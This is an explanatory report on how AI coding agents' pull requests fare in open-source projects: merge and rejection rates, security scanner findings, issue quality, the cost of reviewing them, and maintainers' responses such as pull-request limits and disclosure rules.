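Xia and Miller also ran two security scanners on the files each commit changed, before and after the change. Semgrep looks for insecure patterns in source code. Per changed line, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep warnings as people's, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. For OSV-Scanner, which looks for outside packages with known vulnerabilities, the ratios were 1.10 and 1.15.

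Scanners raise false alarms, so these figures don't show how many weaknesses an attacker could use. Developers made security fixes to agents' lines only slightly more often than to people's, and that difference could be due to chance. Either many of the warnings were harmless, or nobody had fixed the weaknesses yet. Liu and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by automatic code checkers were still in the latest version of the code.

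Maintainers seem more cautious when a pull request is explicitly about security. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,130 such closed agent pull requests, and people had merged 61.5% of them, compared with about 77% of the rest.

There is less evidence on whether agents make a project harder to maintain in the long run. He et al., as summarised by Xia and Miller, studied 807 repositories that adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but the code became more complex and stayed that way. It also drew more warnings from code checkers, and both problems eventually slowed the projects down. Developers can also use Cursor as an ordinary code editor with AI features, so agents' pull requests may account for only part of these effects.

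Xia and Miller tracked their 182 projects month by month. When agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. The increase was about the same for commits by people alone, so people did some of the extra repair work. This doesn't prove that the agents' code caused the extra work, because a fast-growing project may both use agents more and have more bugs to fix.

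## Which kinds of fixes do agents complete, and where do they fail?

Sweep's founders recommended it for small tasks with an obvious solution. Its documentation gave adding menu items and moving a function to a different file as examples. Sweep could fix a bug only if the user already had a good idea of the cause, because it couldn't run the program to investigate. Later project pages suggested using it to add type hints and improve test coverage.

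Sweep's *Welcome*, a page for new users, listed tasks the tool couldn't do: converting a whole codebase to a different machine-learning library, making website icons from a logo, and setting up sign-in with the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Sweep also warned users not to write "fix typos" or "write tests", because the tool would get confused and crash. Typos are easy to fix, but "fix typos" doesn't mention a file or a feature, so Sweep's search had little to match.

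### How large a change Sweep could make

The founders also advised users to keep changes below a certain size:

| Where the limit appears | Lines changed | Files changed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep 0.4.3 | Under 200 | Under 3 | About July 2023 |
| Sweep's page on limitations | 150 | 3 | About July 2023 |
| Sweep's guide for advanced users | Under 300 | Under 5 | Unknown |
| Sweep 2.0.0 | 150 | 3 | Probably 2024 |
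| Sweep 2.1.0 | 400 | 10 | Probably 2024 |

The dates are estimates. Version 0.4.3 already used the 32,000-token GPT-4, which Sweep adopted in July 2023, and Sweep 0.5.0 includes a screenshot from 11 July. The limitations page mentions the same context window but lists documentation search as a future feature, and Sweep had that feature by August. The developers uploaded versions 2.0.0 and 2.1.0 with a tool that came out in 2024.

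The limit rose overall, but perhaps not in steps. The guide with the 300-line limit could be older or newer than version 2.0.0, so Sweep's pages may have been inconsistent. The limit also jumped from 3 files to 10 between neighbouring versions, which looks more like a late update to the page than a sudden improvement in the tool.

These limits were advice, and the founders didn't publish success rates by size of change. Users who exceeded the limits could expect to correct the pull request repeatedly through comments.

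The size of the fix probably wasn't the main obstacle in 2023. The human-written fixes in SWE-bench changed 33 lines on average, so at least three-quarters of them must have changed fewer than 150. Yet GPT-4 resolved hardly any of the issues, even when it was given the right files.

### What the models' patches left out

Models wrote much shorter patches than people did. Jimenez and colleagues compare an average of 30.1 lines for the models with 74.5 for the reference patches, but 30.1 is GPT-3.5's average. The other models' patches averaged only 17 to 21 lines, so the gap can look even larger.

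But the 74.5 covers every reference patch in the benchmark, while the models' figures cover only patches that applied, which tended to be for smaller fixes. Comparing the same tasks gives a narrower gap:

| Model | Length of its patches | Length of reference patches for the same tasks | Lines it added or removed | Lines the reference patches added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19.6 | 44.1 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
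| GPT-4 | 20.9 | 33.6 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.1 | 39.6 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 17.6 | 37.8 | 2.8 | 14.4 |

GPT-4's patches changed about half as many lines as the human ones, and Claude 2's changed about a third as many. These counts exclude the unchanged lines shown around each edit, which are included in a patch's length.

In 11 patches that researchers examined, Claude 2 and SWE-Llama tended to write basic Python instead of using existing libraries or functions from elsewhere in the project. The models addressed only the problem in the issue and largely ignored the project's conventions, such as its import style. Human developers often also restructured the surrounding code to prevent related problems later.

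Eleven patches is a small sample, and the models saw only the files that needed changing, so they couldn't have known about useful functions in other files. A longer patch isn't necessarily better, since a maintainer may well prefer one that fixes only the reported bug. Ignoring project conventions was a more lasting problem, and it was still one reason METR's maintainers rejected patches by 2025 models.

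### Which tasks lead to a merge

By 2025, there were enough pull requests to compare types of task. Ehsani and colleagues did this for the 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev subset:

| Type of task | Pull requests | Codex | Copilot | Devin | All five agents | All five, with the same mix of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 3,887 | 92% | 61% | 71% | 84% | 83% |
| CI | 411 | 86% | 63% | 61% | 79% | 79% |
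| Tests | 2,356 | 84% | 37% | 50% | 79% | 71% |
| Build | 627 | 87% | 50% | 58% | 74% | 76% |
| New features | 14,450 | 81% | 38% | 54% | 71% | 69% |
| Refactoring | 2,288 | 80% | 48% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Bug fixes | 8,106 | 82% | 42% | 43% | 64% | 69% |
| Performance | 340 | 68% | 27% | 35% | 55% | 56% |

"Build" covers the scripts and settings that turn source code into a finished program, and refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.

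The combined merge rates for the five agents partly reflect which agent did each type of task. Codex, which had the highest merge rate overall, opened 86% of the pull requests for tests but 54% of those for bug fixes. The last column shows what the rates would be if every type of task had the same mix of agents as the whole subset. With this adjustment, bug fixes are merged as often as new features and almost as often as refactoring. Documentation still has the highest rate and performance the lowest.

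This makes sense, because a mistake in a help page can't crash the program, and a reviewer can judge the text by reading it. To judge whether a change makes a program faster, someone has to measure it under realistic conditions, and a change that speeds up one case can slow down another. The last column doesn't adjust for differences between projects, which may explain some of the gaps.

In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, narrow, clearly defined tasks generally had higher and steadier merge rates than tasks that required a broad understanding of the project. These differences were smaller in the last quarter of the time each project had used agents.

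The size of the change matters less than Sweep's advice might suggest. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request from Ehsani's data, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper reports that each extra line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but the coefficient in its model implies a fall of only 0.3% per thousand lines. A few enormous pull requests may obscure a larger effect among ordinary ones.

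Failed CI checks are a better warning sign. Each failed check is associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. If a pull request would otherwise have an 80% chance of being merged, three failed checks would correspond to a chance of about 71%.

### Faulty code, duplicates and silence

Ehsani's team also drew a random sample of 600 rejected pull requests, spread across the five agents, and read the discussions to find the main reason for each rejection. They could still open 562 of them:

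| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 228 |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 |
| The change made builds or tests fail | 99 |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 |
| The project didn't want the change | 24 |
| Only setup or test content | 13 |
| The agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| Wrong or missing description | 7 |
| Licence problem | 4 |
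| Wrong branch | 2 |

Failed checks, wrong or incomplete code, and ignored instructions together account for 142 pull requests (25%), the same number as duplicates.

A duplicate pull request may contain good code. In one example from the study, a maintainer closed a pull request because a newer one combined several related changes, so the agent's useful work may still have ended up in the project. Some developers may also create duplicates deliberately by giving several agents the same task and keeping the best result. Other duplicates waste effort, for example when an agent doesn't check whether someone else is already working on the issue.

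Some pull requests were never meant to be merged, such as one titled "testing DO NOT MERGE". Others proposed unwanted changes. A maintainer found one of these too large and commented, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

The 228 pull requests without a response are the hardest to interpret, because a maintainer may have read the code and judged it bad, or may never have looked at it.

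Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tried to reduce this problem by leaving out pull requests without human comments. They examined 353 rejected pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. In 126 (35.7%), they found clear evidence of a fault, such as a failed test or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were duplicates, inactive, test runs or closed for other workflow reasons. They still couldn't find a reason for the remaining 117 rejections (33.1%).

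When Peralta and colleagues could identify why a pull request was rejected, the reason was a failure by the agent in 53% of cases. Across all 353 rejections, the share could be anywhere from 36% to 69%, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were also due to agent failures. The paper's conclusion that agents' failures weren't the main cause of rejection is therefore too strong, because it effectively assumes that the unexplained rejections had other causes.

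Their figures also help explain why rejection rates differ so much between agents:

| Agent | Closed pull requests rejected | Rejections with a visible fault | All closed pull requests rejected for a visible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 46% | 24% | 11% |
| Copilot | 41% | 33% | 14% |
| Codex | 29% | 48% | 14% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Maintainers rejected Devin's pull requests much more often than Codex's, but visible faults were about equally common in both. Most of the difference in rejection rates comes from workflow reasons and unexplained closures. The estimate for Copilot is based on only 57 rejections, and hidden faults among the unexplained cases could change these results.

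A pull request with faults can still be merged if someone corrects it first. Of 364 merged pull requests that the same researchers examined, the agent revised 28 after a reviewer's feedback, and reviewers added their own commits to another 28. These corrections mostly dealt with missing tests, CI settings and project conventions, and less often with the main function of the code. Copilot opened only 49 of the 364 merged pull requests, but 29 of the 56 that were corrected.

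### What in an issue predicts success

Most pull requests in these studies have no recorded issue, so they can't show how an issue's wording affects the result. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) studied 3,180 Copilot pull requests that had a recorded issue. It counted the title, the description and any comments written before Copilot starts as part of the issue, because Copilot receives all of them.

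GPT-5-mini rated each issue three times, from 0 to 5 on 32 criteria that were partly based on GitHub's advice to Copilot users, and the majority rating counted. Sayagh checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model's division into good and poor issues 83% of the time. This rose to 89% after he reassessed the criteria with the most disagreement, a procedure that tends to raise agreement.

For each criterion, Sayagh compared the merge rate of issues rated 4 or 5 with that of issues rated 3 or less. Some of the differences, in percentage points, were:

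| An issue with a high rating... | Difference in merge rate |
|---|---|
| Contains all the information needed to do the work | +16.7 |
| Asks for one small change without unrelated goals | +16.4 |
| Asks for a common kind of task | +13.1 |
| Describes normal and exceptional behaviour | +10.7 |
| Avoids vague wording | +8.4 |
| Divides the work into concrete steps | +7.6 |
| Names the affected part of the program | +7.2 |
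| Suggests an approach | +6.1 |
| Mentions outside libraries or services involved | −6.9 |
| Specifies versions or configuration | −9.4 |
| Gives steps to reproduce the problem | −11.5 |
| States performance requirements | −33.8 |

Of the 118 issues rated high on all the criteria associated with more merges, 77% led to a merge, compared with 46% of the 292 issues rated low on all of them.

People probably write steps to reproduce a bug more often for difficult bugs than for simple changes, and difficult bugs are harder to fix with or without the steps, so this result isn't evidence that users should leave them out. Similarly, an issue that mentions an outside service usually describes a task that depends on one. The large difference for performance is based on only 21 issues, and Sayagh found no clear reason for their rejections. The difference is consistent with the low merge rate for performance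 work in Ehsani's table, but both studies use AIDev, so they aren't independent.

The positive differences may also be misleading. Simple tasks are easier to describe briefly and completely, so agents may resolve clear issues more often partly because the tasks are easier. To separate the effect of clarity from that of difficulty, researchers would have to give agents the same task with different descriptions. The CodeScout experiments came closer to this by adding context to existing issues, which helped weaker agents most.

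Sayagh also trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from an issue whether its pull request would be merged. The model used ratings of the issue, the length of its title, description and comments, and the number of earlier pull requests in the project. Sayagh trained it on 100 random samples and tested it each time on the issues left out.

The usual measure of such a model is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen merged pull request a higher probability of being merged than a randomly chosen closed one. The median AUC here was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the pull requests the model predicted would be merged, 69% were, compared with probably a little under 60% of all the pull requests.

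The model's predictions are useful but far from reliable. Most of their predictive power comes from sources other than the quality of the writing, because text lengths and project history alone gave an AUC of 69%. A better-defined scope raised the predicted chance of a merge by up to 13 percentage points. Longer descriptions lowered it by up to 9 points, and more text in the comments lowered it by up to 11. Projects with many merged pull requests had lower chances, perhaps because large projects are harder to change.

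### One issue, rewritten

A Windows user who ran into the `/tmp` bug in Sweep's own code might have written, "The app crashes on my laptop, please fix." A better issue would consist of these sentences:

| Sentence in the issue | Step it helps | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| "On Windows, saving a file fails because the code writes to `/tmp`, which doesn't exist there." | Finding the cause | The agent probably works on Linux, where it can't reproduce the crash. |
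| "This happens in `sweepai/app/ui.py`, and possibly in other files." | Searching | The agent has a starting point and a reason to look for every `/tmp`. |
| "Use the folder that `tempfile.gettempdir()` returns instead." | Planning and editing | The agent doesn't have to choose among several similar functions. |
| "Saved files must still be there when another part of the program needs them." | Editing and self-review | This rules out a temporary folder that Python deletes after use. |
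| "Add a test that sets a different temporary folder and checks that the file is saved there." | Testing | The test fails on the old code even on Linux, where `/tmp` exists. |
| "Don't change anything else about how files are saved." | Editing and human review | The patch stays small, so a reviewer can check it quickly. |

Sweep recommended a shorter version that named only the file and the change: "In sweepai/app/ui.py, use an os-agnostic temp directory". This would have helped the search, but the agent could still have chosen the wrong function or missed other files.

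A current agent needs the second sentence less, because it can search for `/tmp` itself. It benefits more from the sentences about keeping the files and leaving other behaviour alone, since the code may not show what the maintainers want.

But someone must diagnose the bug before writing such an issue, and by then a two-line fix might take them less time than the issue. A user who doesn't know the cause can still add the operating system, what they were doing and the full error message. The message would probably include `/tmp`, which might be all a current agent needs.

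### Which early limits remain

Sweep's size limits no longer apply to the best agents. Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in about a quarter of its runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where the median solution changes more lines than even Sweep's last limit. Agents still almost always fail at much larger tasks, such as the assignments in SWE-CoWork.

Agents no longer depend on the user to know the cause of a bug. In 2023, Sweep lacked a terminal and debugging tools, which its developers planned to add. Current agents have both, but they can reproduce a bug only if it occurs on the machine they are using.

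Images used to be another obstacle. According to Jimenez and colleagues, 32% of the Matplotlib issues in SWE-bench contained an image, compared with 2% of all issues. These images were often important because Matplotlib draws charts. By version 3.1.1, Sweep could read images but still couldn't edit them.

Agents still struggle when requirements are missing. Users of Sweep, an earlier agent, had to know roughly what the solution should look like. Current agents can work out much more of the solution from the code, but they can't find a decision that nobody wrote down. In SWE-CoWork, they often failed to get this kind of information from colleagues.

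Writing better code wouldn't stop agents from opening duplicate pull requests or proposing unwanted changes. An agent could search the open pull requests before it starts, as Ehsani and colleagues recommend, but only the maintainers can decide whether they want a feature. Some projects also require contributors to sign a licence agreement, which a person has to do for the agent.

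## What does reviewing these pull requests cost?

An agent can turn an issue into a pull request in minutes, but a person has to decide whether the change is correct and whether the project wants it. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and over 90 million a month by mid-2026, but a review "still takes a human about as long as it ever did".

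### When an agent saves time

Suppose a maintainer spends r minutes reviewing each pull request, a share p of them is usable, and each usable one saves v minutes that the maintainer would otherwise have spent on the fix. The agent then saves time only under this condition:

```
p × v > r,   or   v > r / p
```

At 20%, irgolic's rough estimate for AutoPR, a usable fix has to save five times as long as a review takes.

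| Share of usable pull requests | Minutes a usable fix must save if each review takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 12.5 |
| 100% | 10 |

The last row shows that even a perfect agent wastes time when a fix takes longer to review than to write. The two-line Flask check may well be such a fix.

METR's 2025 study provides figures for a rough estimate. A person took 78 minutes to resolve an issue, the agent had a 38% pass rate, and each passing patch needed 26 minutes of further work. If every passing patch were usable after that work, each would save 52 minutes, and the agent would save time overall only if the average review took less than about 20 minutes (0.38 × 52).

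This illustrative model leaves out a lot, including the price of running the agent, the damage from faults that reviewers miss, and anything a contributor learns from a review. It also assumes that the person who spends time on the review is the one who benefits. On a public project, a stranger decides to open the pull request and the maintainer spends time reviewing it.

The model also treats good and bad pull requests as equally slow to review. If a good one takes g minutes and a bad one takes b, the condition becomes:

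```
v > g + b × (1 − p) / p
```

Suppose 20% of an agent's pull requests are usable. If every review takes 20 minutes, each usable fix has to save the maintainer 100 minutes to make up for the time spent reviewing. If the maintainer can reject a bad pull request in two minutes and still spends 20 on a good one, each usable fix only has to save 28. Fast rejection can therefore help as much as a much better agent, though a maintainer who decides in two minutes will sometimes reject good work.

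### A growing queue

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine, the part of a database that runs queries. Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) that the project went from about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. On some days, CI jobs waited more than seven hours to start, until the project moved the tests to contributors' own forks.

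Lamb believes that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to agents, with little or no human checking. GitHub doesn't record this, so he infers it from how people behaved. A backlog doesn't measure hours worked, and it grows faster if maintainers review less. But in an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) wrote that he often took weeks to get back to DataFusion's regular contributors.

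*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Some respondents (25.9%) described low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers as a major problem.

The survey also asked how likely people were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed CI. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

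| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is largest for refactoring, where the tests may not catch every accidental change. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation. People annoyed by AI pull requests may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

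Records of actual reviews show a smaller difference in the same direction. Zhong and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, examined 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

If a program could identify the good pull requests in advance, maintainers could read those first. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, used AIDev data to predict which pull requests would be merged, based only on what is visible when a pull request opens, such as its description, size and project. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines the share of predicted merges that are correct with the share of actual merges that the model finds. A program that always predicts "merged" would do almost as well, scoring 0.957, because 91.8%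 of the pull requests were merged.

Sayagh also used the area under the curve, which is a fairer measure. The model scored 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its most useful inputs included the lengths of the title and description, which an agent can easily change.

Review effort was even harder to predict. The models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% in time to merge. Pansuriya and colleagues suggest that much of the rest depends on things like how busy the reviewers are. Their models could give a maintainer little more than a rough hint about what to read first.

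### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, but can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

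The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But review changed a great deal:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | About twice as many |
| Pull requests reviewed by any person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
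| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers dealt with the extra work mostly by looking less closely. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so the number with none rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

The flat revert rate is weak evidence that this did no harm. Somebody has to notice a fault before they can revert the change, which is less likely if fewer people read the code. He and colleagues also warn that reverts miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but more slowly than the number of pull requests.

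The company was also an unusually favourable case. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and its reviewers were paid and worked with the code's authors, so they could ask questions in person and expect answers. Volunteers reviewing strangers' code don't have these advantages.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar changes outside this company, in repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI pull requests, and to 46% for the others. Longer pull requests could explain part of the fall, but reviewers seem to be giving each line less attention in both groups.

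### "I could have dropped that issue into an agent"

The maintainers who object most strongly often use agents themselves. Tim Saucer, who also works on DataFusion, received three agent-written pull requests for the same problem in one day. He objects in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* (Saucer, 2026) that he "could have dropped that issue into an agent just as easily". Lamb likewise says he can improve AI-generated code himself, and that doing it through someone who pastes his comments into a chatbot only adds work.

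In the model's terms, they argue that v is much smaller than it looks. If a maintainer can run the same agent, a stranger's pull request saves only the minute or two needed to give the issue to the agent, not the hour the fix would take by hand, and the maintainer still has to review the result. A better agent doesn't change this, because the maintainer can use it too.

The argument applies only to output that nobody has examined. Saucer suggests that contributors find the root cause, check that the agent solved the right problem, leave failed attempts in the commit history and write the description themselves. A contributor who does this has done part of the reviewer's job. In Lamb's example, a pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 over several revisions and became much easier to check.

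Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, has had a better experience. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The early AI fixes he saw, mostly in other people's forks, patched symptoms and weren't worth merging. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says AI fixes have gone from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right over the past year. They often still need work, so he runs two AI review tools before reading a patch closely, and sometimes finishes the patch himself.

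He values these pull requests mainly because each one shows him a problem that a real user had. An agent can't supply this if the maintainer doesn't already know about the problem. But a pull request only has this value if the contributor uses the software, and Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many don't. Neil describes how someone can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find faults in them and open pull requests, just to make their GitHub profile impress employers.

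Both sides may be right about their own projects. Most of de Icaza's contributors seem to have run into a bug in a library they use. At DataFusion, Lamb saw several accounts that had sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and their owners probably did not use all of that software. De Icaza concedes that his way of reviewing would be hard to scale up where a few maintainers are already overstretched. None of these writers measured how much time they spent or saved.

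Reviewing these pull requests has drawbacks besides the time it takes. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that when fifteen maintainers discussed AI at the EuroPython conference in 2026, they kept returning to the loss of human connection. Lamb used to enjoy reviews because they helped his projects and taught him new techniques, but he says he learns little from a chatbot's reply.

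### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Maintainers often call unwanted AI contributions "AI slop". The software analyst firm RedMonk describes it as the result of someone pasting a GitHub issue into ChatGPT and submitting the answer without checking that it works.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in their titles or labels. After removing false matches, it found 1,786 from 76 repositories. The earliest dates from July 2024, and the monthly number peaked at 342 in May 2026. Many projects don't use such labels, so the real total is higher.

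Of these pull requests, 97.9% were closed without a merge, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed about nine in ten, and bots or the pull requests' own authors closed the rest. The study selected pull requests that maintainers had already condemned, so the high share doesn't show that nearly all agents' pull requests are bad. The hours measure how long the pull requests stayed open, not how long maintainers spent reviewing them. Most of the pull requests were small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files, and two-thirds linked to an issue.

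The researchers also recorded the reasons that maintainers gave, sometimes several for one pull request:

| Reason given by maintainers | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 |
| The change added nothing useful | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
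| The author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Didn't fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| Failed to build | 42 |

Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, about a quarter of the total, although Raskin and colleagues write that they gave none in most cases. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied 42% of the sample and most of the unexplained cases. Without these projects, the number of unexplained cases falls to 100, or about one in ten of those remaining.

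Maintainers who give no reason may be tired, or may have a policy of not arguing with spammers. A simpler explanation, based on the model, is that writing a reason takes time and they expect nothing in return.

### Do limits on pull requests help?

On 17 June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting that caps how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a repository. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that an agent opens for someone count towards that person's limit. In August, GitHub extended the setting to all of an organisation's repositories at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

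The limit is meant to make contributors choose their best work. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says it has made his team want to review pull requests again. His comment appears in GitHub's own promotion of the feature, which includes no before-and-after figures.

DataFusion set its per-person limit at three, and on 1 December Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing. It might have climbed faster without the limit, but a per-person limit has little effect when many people each send one or two. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 authors, and the median author had opened one. Even a lifetime limit of one per person would have stopped only 712 of them (40%), and a limit of three would have stopped fewer.

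A cap also counts only open pull requests, so a contributor can send another as soon as a maintainer closes a bad one. It would have stopped the account that opened 12 in under three hours, unless that person had marked them as drafts. GitHub acknowledges that per-repository limits don't stop people who spread their pull requests across hundreds of projects, and says it is looking for ways to catch them.

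### Disclosure rules

Other projects require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI assistance, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a person to be involved.

Disclosure helps a reviewer know where to be careful, but it doesn't reduce the amount of code to check. It also depends on contributors being honest. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Some of those projects didn't require disclosure, and some contributors may not have used AI, so these figures don't measure how many people broke a rule.

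People also have less reason to be honest about using AI if the project then rejects their work. De Icaza offered a small, tested bug fix to Godot, an open-source game engine, and described how he had used AI. Godot rejected the fix under its AI rules. He had sent it as a trial for some 60 to 80 improvements that his team had already made in its own copy of the engine. The team now keeps such patches to itself. He argues that projects should ask whether the contributor understands the change, has tested it and can discuss it.

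That would be a better test than disclosure alone, but finding out what someone understands may take several rounds of questions, while a maintainer can read a disclosure line in a second. Within minutes, Lamb often gets replies that look like unedited AI output, so even a fluent answer isn't good evidence of understanding.

### Refusing outside code

Some projects have stopped accepting pull requests from strangers. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two of them, the drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue. Flue automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion.

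If Lamb and Saucer are right about unexamined output, this loses little, because the project keeps the report of the problem and discards only code that its own agents could write. It also takes almost no human time. But Flue treats a carefully tested patch the same as a careless one, so a contributor who has spent days on a difficult bug has little reason to do it again.

Turning away outside contributors doesn't make a project secure, either. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) points out that in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from accounts that the projects already trusted.

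### Maintainers with their own agents

Fred Schott, who created Flue, also runs the web framework Astro. Agents there sort new issues, reproduce bugs and have the user confirm that a proposed fix works before a maintainer looks at it. The user's test is particularly helpful because it runs on the machine where the bug occurred.

Vercel built a larger system for its AI SDK, a toolkit for adding AI to apps, after the project had accumulated more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. One agent reproduces a bug, another fixes it and another reviews the fix. Vercel engineer Lars Grammel says a team can learn to trust a particular agent and prompt after seeing how well they handle a certain type of bug. A maintainer can't do this with a stranger's pull request, because they don't know which model or instructions produced it.

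Vercel reports that four weeks after the system started, it was writing 25–35% of the project's merged pull requests and closing 70–80% of issues. Four weeks is too short to show whether the fixes last, and an issue can be closed without being solved. The figures also leave out the time it took to build the system and the cost of running it, which a volunteer project might not be able to afford.

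A maintainer's own agents may raise the share of usable fixes, but someone still has to review the fixes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 13–23% let it write review comments on its own. De Icaza's tools catch design flaws that would take him hours to find. Lamb, however, increasingly sees maintainers approving pull requests apparently just because an agent did, and says that code quality has suffered. He now checks approved pull requests before they are merged and requests changes more often.

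### What happens to newcomers

The quickest filters are based on who sent the code. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old. The Transformers project has a bot that flags new accounts. Since October, GitHub has let maintainers exempt people from pull-request limits if their accounts are old enough or they have had enough pull requests merged in the project, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated.

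The objection in that article is that such filters also exclude human newcomers. A student who has written a careful fix by hand may have a month-old account and no merged pull requests, just like someone sending out raw AI output. Lamb admits that newcomers need reviews to build the record that the filters require, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way.

Nobody has measured how many newcomers these filters turn away. Only 4.1% of the contributors in the study by Raskin and colleagues protested, which suggests that mistakes may be uncommon. But a beginner whose first pull request is closed within hours may leave without protesting, and the researchers acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken inexperienced people's work for AI output. Afroz and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues also cite, estimate that the merge rate of one-time contributors is about 18% lower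 than it would have been without the spread of AI contributions. These contributors' pull requests may have got worse, or maintainers may have become stricter with them.

GitHub's exemptions do less harm than a ban, because someone with a new account can still open a few pull requests. The reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they cared more about behaviour than reputation. When judging a newcomer's AI pull request, 82.4% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. Before reviewing a suspected careless one-off contribution, 55.6% would ask the contributor to show that they understood the change.

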